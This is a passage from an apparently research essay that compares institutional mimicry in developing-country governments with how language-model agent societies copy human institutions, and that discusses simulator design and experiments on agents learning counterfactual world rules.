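Mimicry in biology benefits the mimic. Scientific American's classic example is the scarlet king snake, whose resemblance to the coral snake helps it avoid predators. Sociologists who took up related ideas did not treat copying as a disorder either. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt certain offices and procedures because the people around them consider these proper, and often keep them separate from the daily work. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) attributed the similarity of modern organisations to pressure from those an organisation depends on, shared professional training, and uncertainty, which leads organisations to imitate others that seem successful.

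Krause objects that Pritchett and colleagues cast institutional copying as purely negative. Between 1868 and 1912, Japan copied its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia, and benefited greatly. Sweden, Chile and Mexico drew on foreign models for successful budget reforms. Governments rarely know exactly why an institution works, so it is sensible to start from one that seems to work and then adapt it.

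Pritchett and colleagues have a partial answer. They accept copying where a problem has the same technical solution everywhere, as with vaccines, but object to it where the work depends on many face-to-face decisions, as in schools and courts. Policing also depends on such decisions, yet Japan's borrowed police system succeeded. The remaining disagreement is mostly about adaptation, which both sides think essential. Japan's case also shows that it can be hard to tell early on whether a borrowed institution has failed or is still developing, since an observer in the first year might have seen only foreign uniforms and organisation charts.

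Institutions can also change their function long after they are founded. UNU-WIDER, the United Nations' research institute for development economics, observes that South Africa's tax institutions, which date from apartheid, have slowly come to serve redistribution. But they already collected tax effectively, so Japan is a better example of a borrowed form that came to work.

Krause also defends some copying that is plainly insincere. Donors have required poor countries to write poverty-reduction strategies in a standard format, which often fitted badly with how those governments worked. Governments that wrote one anyway got debt relief and cheaper loans, which was easier than raising taxes. Pritchett and colleagues accept that mimicry can be an organisation's best strategy, but they object to what it does to public services.

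Krause is most critical of what he calls institutional ventriloquism. In a very fragmented state, nobody in government really chooses the reform. Foreign donors propose it, and foreign-funded consultants write it and carry it out. In a study of eight countries recovering from conflict, seven tried to introduce multi-year budget plans, often while still struggling to make the annual budget credible, and only one succeeded.

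Another criticism is that the mimicry thesis is too gloomy. The aid researcher Terence Wood notes in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011) that health and education have improved in most of the poorest countries, so copied institutions may let states govern "well enough". Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge these gains but say their subject is the failure of deliberate reforms. Andrews and colleagues add that new technology or higher incomes can improve people's lives while the state stays as weak as before. That is true, and it means good outcomes and bad institutions can coexist for a long time.

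Economies can also grow rapidly without their states becoming much more capable. *Exits from the Four-lane Highway to National Development* (Pritchett, 2025) examines 13 Asian countries during long periods of rapid growth. State capability fell in four of them and rose by less than 10% in five. It rose by 44% in Indonesia, so stagnation is not inevitable. Pritchett doubts that countries can reach high incomes with weak states, but admits that economists do not understand well how income and state capability develop together. Prosperity in an agent society is therefore poor evidence that its government works.

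### The transplant effect

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, studied borrowing on a larger scale. Many countries took their formal law from abroad, often through colonisation. They compared two explanations for why some legal systems work better than others. One is the family the law belongs to, such as English common law or French civil law, and the other is how each country received its law.

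Berkowitz and colleagues used data from 49 countries to study "legality", meaning how effective a country's legal institutions are. They counted a country that imported its law as receptive if it had adapted the law to local conditions or if its population already knew the law's basic principles. Legality was higher in receptive countries, and in countries that had developed their own law, than in the other importers. The way a country received its law mattered more than the legal family. It also had a strong indirect effect on economic development, through legality.

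This evidence is useful because it separates the content of an institution from the way it arrived, which case studies rarely do. But nobody assigned legal systems to countries at random. A country with able judges and officials is more likely to adapt a foreign code well, and would probably have had better courts under any code. Such explanations are hard to rule out with 49 countries.

### Do agent societies mimic in the same way?

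Agents have ready-made institutions to copy. An agent can write the rules of a court in a single reply because its training text contains many descriptions of courts, much as a ministry can get a model law from a consultant. Neither has to go through the trial and error that produced the originals.

In both cases, feedback on whether an institution works can also be weak. With the useless police station in Emergence World, for example, even a sensible agent may keep complaining if its prompt confirms that a complaint was filed but doesn't show whether it had any effect. An easy check is to show the agents what their institution has achieved. If they then drop it, poor feedback was probably what kept it going, and if they keep it, there is some other cause.

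The comparison is looser for the audience. Agent societies do have one, since researchers count votes and new laws, and elections are more interesting to report than inactivity. But this audience does not reward the agents during a run. If it influences them, it is more likely to do so earlier, during training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater can see that a constitution is well written but not whether anyone would obey it.

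The biggest difference between governments and AI models that copy institutions is their motive. Governments copy for money and legitimacy, so they should stop when copying no longer brings either. Pritchett and colleagues favour Cash on Delivery, in which donors pay for measured results and let the government choose the method. Wood expects this to fail because leaders in badly governed countries may lack the power to respond. A model that builds a court because its training text is full of courts isn't seeking money or legitimacy, so changing the rewards may do much less. In the rebuilt Emergence World, removing a reward for crime had no consistent effect, which is weak evidence for this, although it concerns crime rather than institutions.

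Deleting an instruction can also help show whether a behavior came from that instruction or from training text. Flora's inaction tax in Emergence World was closer to ventriloquism than to mimicry, because the idea came from its role description. A tax of that kind should disappear when the designer deletes the instruction, whereas a habit from training text should remain and also appear in agents with quite different roles.

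Governments that copy institutions for money also tend to include people who know they are doing so. The Mozambican officials could explain why their new system didn't suit them. If agents were putting on a show, some might admit it in their private notes while praising the institution in public, whereas agents repeating a familiar pattern should write about the empty court as though it worked. Researchers can read these notes, an advantage most people who study governments lack, although a model's account of why it did something may be wrong.

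Premature load bearing probably carries over best to AI agents, because it requires no motive. The Tang China workflow, whose review office kept rejecting plans when it ran on the Kimi model, is a likely example. Simplifying the institution should help in such a case, but it would not help equal quotas in the damaged fishery, which are already simple and fail because they do not fit that world. Researchers who find agents struggling with an institution should therefore try a simpler version before they conclude that it does not fit the world.

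The transplant effect is harder to apply to agents. Berkowitz and colleagues counted a country as receptive if it had adapted the law or if its people already knew the principles. Agents built on language models meet only the second condition. They are about as familiar with human law as any population could be, but they have not adapted it to the world they are in. That familiarity should help them run a court in a village that resembles a human one, but it might make it harder for them to think of anything else in a world where courts do harm.

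### Harmful customs that last

Not every bad institution that survives is a sign of empty copying. In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued against the assumption that a long-lasting custom must be useful. He collected cases of societies that kept practices which damaged their members' health or threatened the society's survival. These societies had their own cultures and histories and were not imitating another society's institutions.

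*Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985) uses mathematical models of how culture spreads to explain why people adopt harmful habits. Working everything out for oneself is slow and risky, so people do well on average by copying what is common or what successful people do. But they can't always tell which habits made someone successful, so they copy harmful ones along with useful ones. For example, people who spend many years on education and a career often gain prestige and have few children, and others who imitate them end up with fewer children too. "Maladaptive" here means that a habit reduces the number of descendants, which isn't a failure if the person wanted a small family. But people can pick up habits they would regret just as easily.

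So if agents keep a ruinous tax for fifty rounds, that does not by itself show that they lack a culture of their own. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give human players the same losses, information and power to repeal the tax, and measure how long they took to repeal it.

One important difference between agents and Boyd and Richerson's learners is whom they copy. People mostly copy others who live in the same place, so a common habit has usually passed at least a rough test against local conditions. A model learned from writers whose advice about quotas is well tested, but not in water where each visitor destroys a tenth of the stock. Copying would be easier to defend if new agents learned from older agents who had already spent some seasons in the damaged fishery.

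## How is an unfamiliar world built for language model agents?

So far the damaged fishery is only a set of calculations. To put agents in it, researchers need a game master, a program or model that works out the results of the agents' actions, like taking fish. The name comes from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player describes the world and decides the results of what the others attempt.

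### One turn in Concordia

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library that gives the role of game master to a language model. Agents state in plain English what they attempt, and the game master decides what happens. Ordinary Python code tracks the quantities that matter to the experiment, such as money, votes or fish, which are called grounded variables. The game master consists of components, each of which handles one aspect of the world, such as where everyone is.

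Suppose the damaged fishery holds 100 fish, and Concordia's random turn order puts an agent called Ada first. The turn would go like this:

1. The game master updates its components and sends Ada the part of the world's state that Ada may see, such as its own location and the size of the stock.
2. The game master asks Ada what it does. Ada answers that it wades in and takes eight fish.
3. The components read this attempt and update themselves if they need to.
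4. The game master gathers the state of every component as text, reasons about the attempt and writes an "event statement", for example that Ada waded in, crushed part of the spawning ground and caught eight fish.
5. The components update again to reflect the event. The stock falls from 100 to 82, since Ada destroyed ten fish and caught eight. Any agent who could see this from the shore receives an observation.
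6. If no component ends the episode, the game master moves on to the next agent.

If Ada had tried to take 200 fish, the game master should have replied that the action was invalid.

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the library, in which the game master is built in the same way as the agents. Both are "entities", which are little more than named containers for the components that determine what they do. An agent can have many components that supply context, such as its memories and plans, but only one that chooses its action. Building entities from components makes it easy to change one thing at a time. For example, the ordinary fishery and the damaged one can share every component except the one that sets how many fish each visitor destroys.

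Researchers can also choose when agents act. Agents can take turns, act at the same time, or act at any time, as on social media. Acting at the same time suits the fishery best, because no agent can see what the others caught before it decides how much to catch.

Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish three purposes for such simulations. An "Evaluationist" wants to compare AI systems under controlled conditions, a "Dramatist" wants a good story, and a "Simulationist" wants a faithful model of some real process. They warn that one scenario can't serve all three equally well. A test of institutions needs the Evaluationist's identical worlds and clear scores, along with the Simulationist's consistent causes. A Dramatist's game master would ruin the test by putting the story ahead of the world's rules. If the villagers set up a fishing council, for example, the game master would let it save the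 fish because that ending is satisfying, even if the council should fail under those rules.

### Can a language model enforce strange physics?

The advantage of a language model as game master is that agents can attempt anything they can describe. Ada might build a raft to avoid trampling the spawning ground, even if no programmer planned for rafts.

The game master has human priors too, because it learned from the same kind of text as the agents. In that text, people who fish don't usually destroy a tenth of the stock by wading into the water. The game master might write that Ada stepped carefully around the spawning ground, and a component that reads the damage from that sentence would record none. Or the agents might set up a court in a world where nothing makes anyone obey it, and the game master might write that the defendant paid the fine. The court would then work only because courts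 usually work in the game master's training text. Random mistakes would only make the results noisier, but these mistakes make the unfamiliar world more like the ordinary one, and the experiment depends on the difference between the two.

In an early test, GPT-4 often got the rules of a world wrong. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 31 text games. When something in the game should have changed, GPT-4 predicted the new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It did better on the direct effects of an action (77.1%) than on changes the environment makes by itself, such as a cup filling under an open tap (49.7%), and it made many arithmetic mistakes. GPT-4 would have been a bad choice for the fishery, because fish stocks regrow by themselves and calculating the regrowth takes arithmetic. These figures are now mainly of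 historical interest.

Later models do better, especially if they see examples. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the exact next state of a simulated household 64.7% of the time without examples and 77.0% with three. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 99.9% after training on records of that household. But that training took tens of thousands of recorded episodes, so somebody must already have built a working version of the world, which the agents could use instead.

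The most relevant measurements come from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), which tested models as simulators of software, such as a computer terminal. On checks with definite right answers, the best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 72.9%. Some of these checks measured whether the model reproduced a normal error, such as the one that occurs when a user tries to delete a file that doesn't exist. Others measured whether it followed an instruction to change normal behaviour, for example by making a command fail for a specified reason. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on normal errors, then on changed behaviour.

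| Simulator | Tool calls | Terminal | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.4 / 72.3 | 81.0 / 68.7 | 59.6 / 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 / 74.3 | 77.0 / 63.9 | 59.1 / 57.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 62.0 | 65.4 / 59.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 / 59.6 | 77.0 / 60.0 | 58.4 / 52.0 |

All four models did worse when they had to depart from normal behaviour, plausibly because of their priors about what is normal. The results do not establish this explanation, because the two kinds of check used different test cases, and on phone, web and desktop screens both Claude models did better on changed behaviour than on normal errors.

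Small error rates add up over a run, even though a fishery is much simpler than a computer terminal and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Five agents acting once in each of 12 rounds take 60 actions. If a game master judged each action correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would make at least one mistake in about 45% of runs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, also reports that models remain much worse at predicting many steps than at predicting one.

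### Code for the physics, words for the rest

Fixed code avoids these errors, because a program that subtracts ten fish for each visitor does so every time. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used AI coding agents to write 36 small worlds as code, at an average cost of about $4 per world generated. Each world's code has separate layers for its rules, what an agent can observe, and how those observations are worded.

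This separation matters because odd wording alone can hurt performance. In some of the worlds, poison restores health and water reduces it. Agents scored higher in these worlds on average (41% against 35%), apparently because the worlds happened to be simpler. When Zhang and colleagues inverted only the wording of ordinary worlds, scores fell by 68.8%. So if agents do badly in a world with strange rules and strange words, the words may be the cause. The damaged fishery should use the same plain descriptions as the ordinary one.

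The drawback of fixed code is that agents can do only what the designer programmed. If there is no code for rafts, Ada can't build one.

Combining code with a language model is usually the best choice. The code computes the physics, while the model translates what the agents say into actions the code recognises and describes the results. Concordia allows this because its components can contain ordinary equations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggests that models can sustain an invented world if they have fixed facts to refer to. Each of its fictional worlds used a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts, and agents that trained on searches in these worlds became better at searching the real web.

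The narrator's descriptions can still mislead the agents. If code empties a chest and the narrator adds muddy footprints to make the scene more vivid, the agents will reasonably look for a thief. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the narrator only the facts an agent is allowed to see and checking its descriptions against the tracked variables. A fixed sentence is safer for the few facts that the test depends on, such as whether the chest is empty.

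### What makes a world usable

A world can have perfectly reliable rules and still be useless as a test. It has to meet four conditions:

- The agents can adopt the human template, but it fails.
- A better arrangement exists, and the agents can carry it out with the actions they have.
- Feedback arrives early enough for the agents to learn from it.
- Simple scripted agents, which follow fixed rules and involve no language model, confirm all of this in advance.

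The village with the rotting chest is one example. Ten villagers live through ten years, and each year has one summer day and one winter day. In summer, every villager gathers four units of food and eats two. In winter there is nothing to gather, but everyone would like to eat two units again. A villager's bag keeps one unit fresh overnight. Anything else has to go into one of four chests in the square, or it spoils. Anyone can open the chests, so the villagers need to agree on how much each may take. As before, a chest holding more than ten units is empty by morning, except in the control village. The agents know that the goal is to maximize the total food eaten.

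The human template is a single village store. Scripted villagers would eat the following amounts over the ten years:

| Script | Control village | Rotting village |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps one unit in their bag and shares nothing | 300 | 300 |
| All spare food goes into one chest | 400 | 200 |
| Spare food is split equally between two chests | 400 | 400 |
| All spare food goes into one chest, but villagers halve their deposits if they find it empty | 400 | 380 |

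The single store is ideal in the control village and maladaptive in the rotting one. Using two chests solves the problem and requires only actions that the single store already uses. The last script shows that the feedback is good enough to learn from. Its villagers lose their stored food in the first winter. The next summer, without needing to understand why the food disappeared, each of them puts one unit in the chest and keeps the other in their bag, so the chest holds exactly ten units and nothing rots. If language model agents were still filling a single chest after ten winters, it would be hard to argue that they had no chance to learn in this world.

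Zhang and colleagues also checked their worlds in advance. Programs tested whether the goals were reachable and the rewards sensible, and then two language models of different strength played each world. If the weaker model consistently scored higher, the researchers concluded that the rewards were close to random and discarded the world. Of 100 initial ideas, 65 led to worlds that passed every check. Comparing models would be riskier here than using scripts, because a stronger model might have learned more about village stores and keep using them for longer. The comparison could then discard the very worlds that work best as tests.

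### Institutions the designer brings along

The designer also has to set rules for how agents meet, trade and settle disagreements, and these rules are institutions too. Maxim Chupilkin's *Artificial Institutions* measured how much such rules matter. Four buyers and four sellers, all language model agents, could each trade one item per round. The experiment varied only the market rules and kept the item's value to each buyer, its cost to each seller and the instructions about payoffs the same. The best possible result was three trades with a total gain of 120.

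The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gain in a call market, where everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. They achieved 71.5% in a continuous double auction, where agents arrive one by one and either accept an existing offer or make their own. They achieved about 66% when only one side could post prices, and the lowest share, 56.4%, when the program paired buyers and sellers at random and each made one proposal.

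Some of these differences have little to do with the agents. When traders are paired at random, even those who never missed a profitable deal would achieve only about 84% of the possible gain on average, because good buyers often meet expensive sellers. In the call market, the program does most of the matching.

The rules also affected who benefited and which model scored best. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers did. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% in the call market and 35.2% in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.8% and 81.4%. The experiment was small, with one set of values and five rounds per market, so the exact figures may not carry over to other markets. But a researcher who had tried only one set of rules could easily have mistaken their effect for a trait of the model.

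Chupilkin's agents had no way to reject the market. Each prompt named the type of market and explained its rules, and the agents could answer only with actions such as BID, ASK, ACCEPT or PASS. If the program found no valid action in a reply, it recorded a pass, so a proposal to pool all the goods and share the gains would have counted as a pass. This design works for comparing markets, but it could not show whether agents can come up with something other than a market.

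A menu that contains "vote" or "pay" causes the same problem less obviously. Agents can infer from a "vote" action that people vote in this world. The action also makes voting easy, and it usually comes with code that counts the votes and enforces the result. Agents who would rather draw lots, or follow whoever was right last time, have to organise this in conversation, without code to carry it out. Similarly, a "pay" action only makes sense if there is a currency, everyone has a balance and sellers accept it. The examples that come with the first version of Concordia include a mayoral election and a market where agents trade magic beans for money. These are convenient to build on, but anyone who does so begins with an election or a currency already in place.

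Letting agents write whatever they like doesn't solve this, because the game master then has to decide what changes when they announce that they have elected Ada. A better approach is to offer simpler actions from which agents can build many institutions. In the rotting village, these could be gathering, eating, putting food in a chest, taking it out and speaking. Agents can still hold a vote by speaking in turn and counting. This will take longer, and the result will bind them only if they choose to follow it or the designer also gives them a general way to enforce rules, such as writing laws as code.

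Researchers can measure the menu's effect by running the same village with and without an action called "pay food tax", which puts food in the first chest. If many more groups rely on a single chest when that action is available, part of the institution comes from the menu.

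## Does it matter whether agents are told the rules of a world or must discover them?

The designer of the rotting village could add a sentence to the agents' prompts saying that any chest holding more than ten units of food is empty by morning. The agents would then only need to calculate that the village's 20 spare units each summer require at least two chests. Without that sentence, they will probably fill one chest, find it empty in winter and have to work out why.

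Agents that are told the rules need to reason from a stated rule that contradicts common knowledge, while agents that must discover them need to notice through experience that a familiar rule no longer holds. An agent could be good at one of these and bad at the other, so an experiment should measure them separately.

### Four versions of one village

Two kinds of village and two ways of learning the rules make four versions of the experiment. Each cell gives what that version tests.

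| | The prompt states the rules | Agents discover the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary village | Whether agents can run a food store at all | What agents build from habit when the habit works |
| Rotting village | Whether agents can reason from a rule that contradicts common knowledge | Whether agents notice that a familiar rule has failed, and act on it |

When both prompts state the rules, the drop in food eaten from the ordinary village to the rotting one measures the effect of having to reason against common knowledge. When neither prompt states them, the drop also includes the effect of having to discover the rule. Subtracting the first drop from the second gives a rough estimate of the effect of discovery.

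The subtraction makes sense only if agents could do equally well in both villages. Here they can, by splitting their food between two chests. Agents in the ordinary village have little to discover, because their training text already describes how a food store works.

### Reasoning from a stated rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 kinds of task, each in an ordinary version and a counterfactual version with a changed rule. For example, models added numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, ran programs in an imaginary version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judged chess openings on a board where knights and bishops had swapped places. The models usually did better than chance on the changed tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. In arithmetic, some models fell from near-perfect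 scores to near zero.

A model might fail such a task because it missed the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easy question that only a model using the new rule would get right, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the full task. Models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which suggests that familiarity helped. Giving models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but did not close it.

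The counterfactual tasks may also have been inherently a little harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and someone who knows a tune in one key may have to recall it in that key before transposing it to another.

Newer models are much better at this, though the improvement is uneven. *EgoSocialArena* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on situations with changed facts or customs, including a game of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors beat rock. GPT-4o answered 52% correctly, while o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, answered 90% correctly. People scored 97%. Small models remained weak. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when a stated rule contradicted what it had learned.

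*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent result. It tests models on 70 text games with unusual rules, such as lilies that grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 69 of the games when its prompt described the rules and the winning condition but gave no advice on strategy. It beat only 18 when it had to discover the rules and the winning condition itself, so discovery accounted for nearly all of the difficulty for this model.

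Most of these rules are arbitrary, however, and an arbitrary rule is easier for a model to accept than one that contradicts its training data about village stores. The games also have definite winning conditions, which questions about society usually lack. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models to explain what would follow from premises such as smartphones never becoming popular. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded each answer on its causal steps and on how well it covered the question. The best of the six, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100. All six scored lower on both measures for history and society than for science and technology.

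Among answers that scored below 60, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 38.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's drifted back towards the real world. Wang and colleagues had no matching questions about the real world, so their scores can't show how much of the difficulty came from the strange premise. But the scores are a reason not to assume that an agent that can follow a strange rule in a puzzle will also work out what that rule means for a tax or a court.

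### Mars: a survival game with altered rules

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the best early test of whether agents can discover the rules of a world that contradicts common knowledge. It alters Crafter, a survival game in which a player explores a grid, finds food and water, avoids monsters and makes tools. The player earns one point for each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or placing a table, and gains or loses a tenth of a point for each unit of health gained or lost.

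Tang and colleagues changed three kinds of rule:

- **Terrain:** where things are and what happens to a player who walks on them. Trees might grow beside sand, and lava might be safe.
- **Survival:** what is dangerous and what is good to eat. Cows might attack, and zombies might be food.
- **Task dependencies:** what a player needs for each task and gets from it. Mining stone might yield diamonds, and a table might take diamonds instead of wood.

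Random changes can easily make a game impossible. If cutting wood requires a wooden pickaxe and making the pickaxe requires wood, nobody can start. Tang and colleagues used a search program to check that a player could reach every achievement, and a simulation to check that the world would not run out of materials. They also made sure every item was obtainable, every tool had a use, and anything that could drain a resource had a counterpart that restored it. They added no new objects, so players met familiar ones that behaved differently.

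They then chose seven altered worlds, covering each kind of change alone, each pair, and all three together. The table gives average rewards. ReAct is GPT-4 alternating between written reasoning and actions, and the second column shows the same agent with a description of *ordinary* Crafter in its prompt. Skill Library saves plans that worked. Induction from Reflection also makes the model write down the rules it has inferred. DreamerV3, which is not a language model, trained in each world for a million steps.

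| World | ReAct | ReAct with ordinary rules | Skill Library | Induction from Reflection | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Tasks | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and tasks | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
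| Survival and tasks | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

Changing only the terrain or only the survival rules hurt performance little, while changing the tasks hurt it a lot. When all three were changed together, the language model agents achieved almost nothing. Skilled Crafter players, who had the same habits to unlearn, earned 16 to 18 points in the altered worlds after five episodes. The language model results come from nine runs each and vary widely, so differences of about a point mean little.

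The drop from 5.0 to 1.8 in the tasks world is larger than that. GPT-4 could already answer 81% of a quiz about Crafter's ordinary rules correctly, and giving it those rules hardly helped it in the ordinary game. In the tasks world, giving it the ordinary rules seems to have made it rely on them more. A designer could cause the same problem by accident, for instance by making a villager a storekeeper and describing how a good store works.

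Tang and colleagues also ran ReAct with the *correct* rules in its prompt, in ordinary Crafter and in the world with altered survival and tasks. This fills all four cells of the design:

| World | Without rules | With that world's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Survival and tasks | 1.5 | 4.9 |

The agent lost 6.2 points in the altered world when it was not told the rules and 3.0 when it was. So about half of the loss came from having to discover the rules, and the rest remained even when the agent could read them. The altered world was not much harder in itself, since DreamerV3 earned 9.6 there after long practice, against 11.5 in ordinary Crafter. The even split comes from one world and one model from early 2024, so it is unlikely to hold for current models. The share due to applying the rules has probably shrunk, since Gemini won 69 times out of 70.

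The agents' records show several kinds of failure. In one world, mining a diamond by hand gave coal, but an agent without an iron pickaxe did not try this deliberately, because diamonds normally require one. When it mined a diamond by accident and received coal, it wrote down that mining diamonds yields diamonds. Another agent correctly noted that a table takes two diamonds, then planned to gather more wood for the table. Poor exploration explains only the first failure. In the second, the agent misread the evidence it had, and in the third, it ignored a rule it had correctly recorded.

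Habits from earlier training also hurt DreamerV3, which was not trained on text. It earned 3.0 in the tasks world after training only in ordinary Crafter, compared with 8.8 after training in the tasks world itself. Learned systems in general rely too much on familiar rules, not just those trained on human writing.

### Games without instructions

By the end of 2026, the best models had become very good at learning some kinds of game by playing them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced visual games with no stated rules or goal. *VISTA* (2026) explains that a game's levels share some mechanics and add others, so a player has to remember what it has learned and keep revising it. The score compares how many actions an agent takes with how many first-time human players take, and gives no credit for unfinished levels. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier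 models scored under 1%.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own setup (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in an adapted one, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes as a provider adapter.

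It is therefore now possible for agents to discover the rules of a new world. But the same model's scores differed by about 30 points between setups, so the software around a model can affect the result. If villagers never work out what is wrong with their chest, a researcher should try changing that software, such as the way it stores the model's notes, before concluding that the model favors village stores.

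The ARC-AGI-3 games are designed to avoid language and outside knowledge, so the player has no familiar institution to unlearn. A model could score 100% on them and still rely on a familiar institution in a world where it doesn't fit, for example by filling a single chest every summer.

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to unlearning. They put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, where the models could push things around and build instruments. One version of the room had ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 had one altered law. In one of these, a force drove a red ball north but paused whenever the model pushed or threw something. The prompt invited the models to explore freely and did not hint that anything was unusual.

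GPT-6 Astra found and properly supported the altered law in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. To succeed, a report had to identify which objects the law affected and under what conditions. Astra once showed that two red balls attracted each other but failed because it had not established how the force depended on distance. Villagers need to know much less than this, because they can save their food by avoiding very full chests even if they never learn that the limit is ten.

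Allowing more turns did not help Astra, which stopped after about 40 whether the limit was 100 or 500. When Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%. This is consistent with an increase from 7 to 12 successful runs out of 42, so part of the rise could be luck.

Other models saw the evidence but didn't pursue it. When the red ball started moving again by itself, Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with the experiment it had planned, whereas Astra postponed its planned experiment to investigate the movement. Models also made mistakes in the room with ordinary physics, where 36.1% of reports failed because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary events without enough evidence. An agent society could make the same mistake and abandon a good food store after one unlucky winter, which is another reason to run the ordinary village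 as well.

### From one agent's discovery to everyone's rule

A player in ARC-AGI-3 can act on a discovery at once, but a villager usually needs the others to cooperate. Suppose Ada realises that the chest is too full and moves two spare units of its own food to a second chest. The first chest still holds 18 units, which is too many, so it is empty by morning. Ada's food survives, but anyone can open the second chest, and the other nine villagers are hungry and might take it.

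If each villager uses only one of these two chests, exactly five have to switch. If only four switch, the first chest holds 12 units and its contents rot, and if six switch, the same happens in the second. Even if all the villagers know the rule, they could still lose food until they agree on who uses which chest. They could also use all four chests, or have everyone divide their food equally, but they would need to agree on these plans too.

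Agents also have to put a discovery in a form that others can use. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example from ARC Prize of the notes Astra kept while playing, which begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". This shorthand evidently worked for Astra, but another agent might not understand it or might see no reason to believe it.

Discovery is also harder in a group. In a single-player game, an unexpected change must come from the player or the game's rules. In a village, a chest could also be empty because someone stole from it. One villager can't easily test the chest alone, because the result depends on what nine others put in it.

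A high score on single-player games therefore shows at most that some agent in the village could find the rule. Researchers should record when the first agent states the rule correctly, when most agents do, and when the village changes how it stores food. A long delay before any agent states the rule suggests that the agents explore poorly or have priors that keep them from looking. A long delay between that first statement and the change in storage means that the village has trouble persuading or coordinating its members.

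### Learning from a description or from experience

People can also make different choices from the same facts, depending on how they learned them. Suppose a gamble wins 1 point nine times in ten and loses 10 points the tenth time. On average it loses 0.1 points a round, so not playing is slightly better. People who read a description of the odds tend to give the rare loss too much weight, while people who learn the odds by playing tend to give it too little. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

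Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, let people choose 100 times between this gamble and a payoff of zero, without telling them the odds. People chose the gamble 71% of the time. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and how its past results were shown. But the models mostly responded to the latest outcome. They avoided the gamble right after a big loss and largely returned to it a round later, while people drew on more of their past experience.

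These were small models from 2024. If newer agents behaved the same way, they would have trouble learning from a chest that rotted only one winter in ten. They might avoid it for a year and then return to it, and a researcher could mistake this short memory for loyalty to village stores.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) made a broader comparison with 20 models and 360 people. They described gambles either by their odds or by a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reasoning models, which Ge and colleagues associate with training in mathematics, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, and changed only modestly when they saw a list instead of the odds. Conversational models changed a great deal. With lists, they chose more like people and moved further from the best average payoff, while people moved closer to it.

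The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it provides little direct evidence about institutions. Its method is still useful because the models read a history that they had not produced themselves. They had to learn from evidence but did not have to gather it, so poor exploration can't explain a model's bad performance under these conditions.

### What to tell the agents

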